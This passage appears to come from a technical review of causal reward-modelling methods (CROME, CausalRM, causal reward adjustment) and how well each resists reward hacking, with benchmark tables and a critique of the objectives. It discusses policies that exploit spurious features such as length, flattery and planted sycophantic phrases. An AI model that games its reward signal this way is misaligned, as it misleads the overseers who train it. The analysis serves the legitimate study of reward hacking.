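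The researchers trained CROME on the UltraFeedback dataset, starting from three base models. With Gemma-2-9B-IT, CROME reached 85.5% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 79.1% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model and 83.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. In a version that reads both responses together, accuracy rose from 81.2% to 87.8%. The largest gains over RRM were in safety, while accuracy on difficult chat questions fell by 3.3 points in the Bradley-Terry version.

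In this design, a language model's judgments of quality determine which features count as causal. When the researchers replaced Gemini with the open model Gemma-3-27B-IT, the version that reads both responses together still scored 85.2%, compared with 82.5% for RRM. The gain therefore doesn't depend on one particular language model, though both models could misjudge quality in the same way.

CROME's edited pairs also train the reward model only to prefer more of a good feature, so it gets no signal about when adding more stops helping. A policy could then exploit a feature that Gemini had correctly identified as causal, as in the earlier example of answers with too many details.

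### The labels decide, or past failures do

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a reward model that does not use a list of features. A language model computes a vector $h$ for a prompt and response, and an encoder turns $h$ into a "causal" part $z^c$ and a "non-causal" part $z^{nc}$. The score depends only on $z^c$. A decoder has to reconstruct $h$ from both parts, which discourages the encoder from discarding information.

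A further network, the adversary, learns to predict the rater's choice from $z^{nc}$. A gradient reversal layer sits between the adversary and the encoder. It flips the sign of the training signal, so the encoder learns to remove whatever information the adversary was using. The whole objective is

$$\min_{\text{all other parts}}\; \max_{\text{adversary}}\; L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 L_{KL}^{c} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3 L_{KL}^{nc} - \lambda_4 L_{\text{adv}}.$$

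Here $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss, $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the reconstruction error and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's prediction error. The two KL terms limit how much information each part can carry.

The part called causal, $z^c$, holds whatever helps to predict the labels. If longer answers usually win, length helps the adversary, so training pushes length out of $z^{nc}$. The decoder still needs it, which favours keeping it in $z^c$, where it can affect the score. Nothing in the objective separates a cause from a reliable correlate. Flattery that sways raters would also belong in the causal part, since Yang and colleagues define spurious features as those "not causally related to human labels".

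CausalRM nevertheless did well in a test with a planted spurious feature. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data, so when only one response in a pair had the phrase, that response was the chosen one 94% of the time. They then tested the reward models on pairs in which the phrase was equally common in chosen and rejected responses. Compared with training on clean data, average accuracy fell by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model but by only 1.7 for CausalRM.

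The objective doesn't readily explain this result, because such a good predictor of the labels should be in $z^c$. Limiting the information in the representation may explain much of it. InfoRM, an earlier reward model with a similar limit but no division into two parts, lost 4.0 points.

Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, take their spurious features from exploitation that has already happened. They study process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. They collect steps that are wrong but score highly and compare them with all other steps, using the features of a sparse autoencoder. A feature counts as spurious if its average value differs enough between the two groups. They then average the score over the values $z$ that these features take in the data:

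$$\hat{R}(x) = \sum_z \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x, Z = z]\, P(Z = z).$$

This formula, called backdoor adjustment, is a standard way to remove the influence of a common cause, and it is valid only if $Z$ is such a cause. A feature that marks difficult algebra could also differ between the two groups, and it might carry real information about whether a step is correct. The method also needs examples of exploitation before it can identify a feature, so it can't predict the first exploit.

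### Results under optimisation

The designs have faced quite different tests:

| Design | What sorted the features | Measure of the true reward | Optimisation pressure | Features nobody listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal reward modelling | Researchers | Sentiment labels, phrase counts, language-model judges | Reinforcement learning | Not tested |
| PRISM | Researchers, with GPT-4o as rater | Language-model judge | Best-of-8 and DPO | Not tested |
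| CROME | Language model | GPT-4 as judge, correct maths answers | Best-of-4 to best-of-32 | Tested with edits to fixed responses |
| CausalRM | Preference labels | Correct maths answers, language-model judge | Reinforcement learning, tracked throughout | No list used, but exploits not identified |
| Selective tie learning | Researchers' edit | Known by construction | DPO on fixed comparisons | Not tested |
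| Causal reward adjustment | Earlier exploits | Correct maths answers | Step-by-step search at one setting | Not tested |

The mathematics experiment with CausalRM comes closest to testing the claim. Yang and colleagues trained both the reward models and the policies from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They measured the true reward by checking final answers, both on problems like those in training and on five other problem sets.

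| Reward model | Ranking accuracy, similar problems | Policy's correct answers | Ranking accuracy, other problems | Policy's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 66.9% | – | 80.0% |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 85.6% | 89.6% |

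During training, the learned reward and the share of correct answers moved together for the policy trained with CausalRM. The other policies became less accurate to varying degrees, and the two measures diverged sharply with InfoRM.

This is evidence that CausalRM leaves less to exploit on these tasks, but it does little to show whether the causal split is responsible. GoalRM learns to represent the goal of a response by contrasting preferred and rejected ones, with no division into causal and non-causal parts. It still achieved about three-quarters of CausalRM's improvement over the ordinary reward model on similar problems. Yang and colleagues' main experiments also did not determine which feature the InfoRM policy had exploited. It could have been spurious, or a cause that the reward model weighted wrongly.

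Fixed benchmarks would not have led a developer to expect InfoRM's collapse in mathematics. On the other problem sets, InfoRM ranked answers almost as accurately as the ordinary reward model, yet its policy gave 33 percentage points fewer correct answers. A version trained on dialogue had also resisted the planted phrase much better than the ordinary reward model.

Yang and colleagues used the language model Qwen3-Max to judge responses in open-ended dialogue. The CausalRM policy won 54.8% of comparisons with the policy trained on an ordinary reward model and lost 12.1%, with the rest tied. Against GoalRM, it won 42.3% and lost 16.1%.

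Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, starting from Llama-3 8B. For their sycophancy data, they added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones. With an ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 responses sampled per prompt for 92.7% of test prompts. The penalty reduced this to 62.6%, and its conditional version to 19.8%.

This measure may exaggerate the improvement. If a phrase appeared in 97% of responses, at the same rate for every prompt, it would appear in all 50 responses for only 22% of prompts. The users in these prompts also suggest the correct answer, so the phrase is true. The experiment therefore tests whether the policy picks up a verbal habit, which is a much easier problem than agreement with mistaken users.

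Their sentiment experiments have an independent true reward, because each review is labelled positive or negative. In the training data, every positive review mentioned a particular topic, such as food. On Yelp reviews, the conditional penalty raised the trained policy's accuracy from about 70% to 98%. On IMDB film reviews, it lowered accuracy from about 74% to 59%, even though it reduced the bias towards the topic. The unconditional penalty raised accuracy on IMDB to 88%. So removing a spurious preference can improve or damage the policy, depending on what else the penalty removes. The policy only had to classify each review as positive or negative, which left little room for new exploits.

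For length, Wang and colleagues compared many runs with different penalties and training settings. Their reward models gave a better trade-off between length and win rate than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. Ye and colleagues report that policies optimised with PRISM had higher win rates and moderate length, using Gemma-9B with either best-of-8 or DPO. Each study tested a feature that the researchers had already targeted.

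Song and colleagues used the adjusted scores to guide a search that kept the four best partial solutions at each step. Averaged over three policies and two reward models, accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on the MATH benchmark and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K, a set of school problems. Changing the selected features lowered the scores of known wrong steps by about 0.04, while changing random features had almost no effect. The method evidently found something that contributed to the errors, but they didn't vary how many partial solutions the search kept to see whether new errors replaced the old ones.

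### Features that nobody had listed

CROME makes the fullest case that this approach protects against unlisted features. It argues that a list of spurious features will always be incomplete, whereas the causes of quality are few and stable. Training on those causes, and using ties to suppress everything else, should therefore make the reward model robust to features that nobody thought of.

They support this with a theorem showing that, in a simplified setting, the error in the learned effects of causal attributes grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes. The theorem assumes that edits are perfect and that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. In the researchers' explanation of the ties, the second assumption fails, because making an answer clearer may also make it longer.

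The ties are meant to deal with such cases, but a reward model can satisfy them without becoming invariant. Let $v$ be 1 if an answer addresses the question and 0 if it does not, and consider the reward

$$r = v\,(q + ws).$$

The model scores every answer to an unrelated question zero, so all the ties hold exactly. It still rewards the spurious feature $s$ with weight $w$ on the original question. A real network may not learn this particular rule, but the tie loss does not prevent it.

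The experimental evidence is stronger. The benchmark reWordBench alters prompts and responses in ways that should not change which response is better, such as paraphrasing, odd punctuation and irrelevant text or code comments. CROME was not trained on these alterations, but the version that is based on Gemma-2-9B-IT and takes both responses as input together outperformed RRM on 21 of the 23. Its overall accuracy was up to 9.1% higher. The ties seem to help, because every version of CROME trained with some kind of tie was more robust than a version trained only on the edited causes.

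Much of this advantage, however, comes from CROME's higher accuracy before the alterations. CROME lost 19.8% of its RewardBench accuracy on the altered texts, and RRM lost 21.5%. Both were therefore quite sensitive to the alterations, CROME only slightly less so. A policy can also discover alterations that raise the score more than those in the benchmark.

The researchers' other evidence comes from best-of-n selection, where they argue that rare spurious features are more likely to appear as $n$ grows. For each of the 2,985 RewardBench prompts, they sampled responses from Gemma-2-9B-IT, selected one with CROME and one with an ordinary reward model, and used GPT-4 to judge which was better. The last column excludes ties.

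| $n$ | CROME's choice better | Ordinary model's choice better | Tie | CROME's share of decided comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

CROME and the ordinary reward model both win more often as $n$ grows, probably because two reward models are less likely to choose the same response from a larger set. CROME's share of the decided comparisons stayed at about two-thirds, but it should have risen if rare features had increasingly misled the ordinary model. CROME is better at judging ordinary responses, but this comparison does not show that its advantage increases with optimisation pressure.

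Results on harmful requests fit the researchers' argument better. Fewer attacks on the WildGuardTest safety benchmark succeeded when CROME selected the responses, and its advantage grew with $n$ without many more refusals of harmless requests. CROME also selected better responses at each $n$ on GSM8K, where correct answers provide an independent true reward, by a fairly steady margin.

All these tests applied mild optimisation pressure. Best-of-32 has a KL divergence of only 2.5 from the starting policy, and an exploit that occurs in one response in a thousand would appear in about 3% of groups of 32. Reinforcement learning could make the same exploit common after the policy had produced it a few times.
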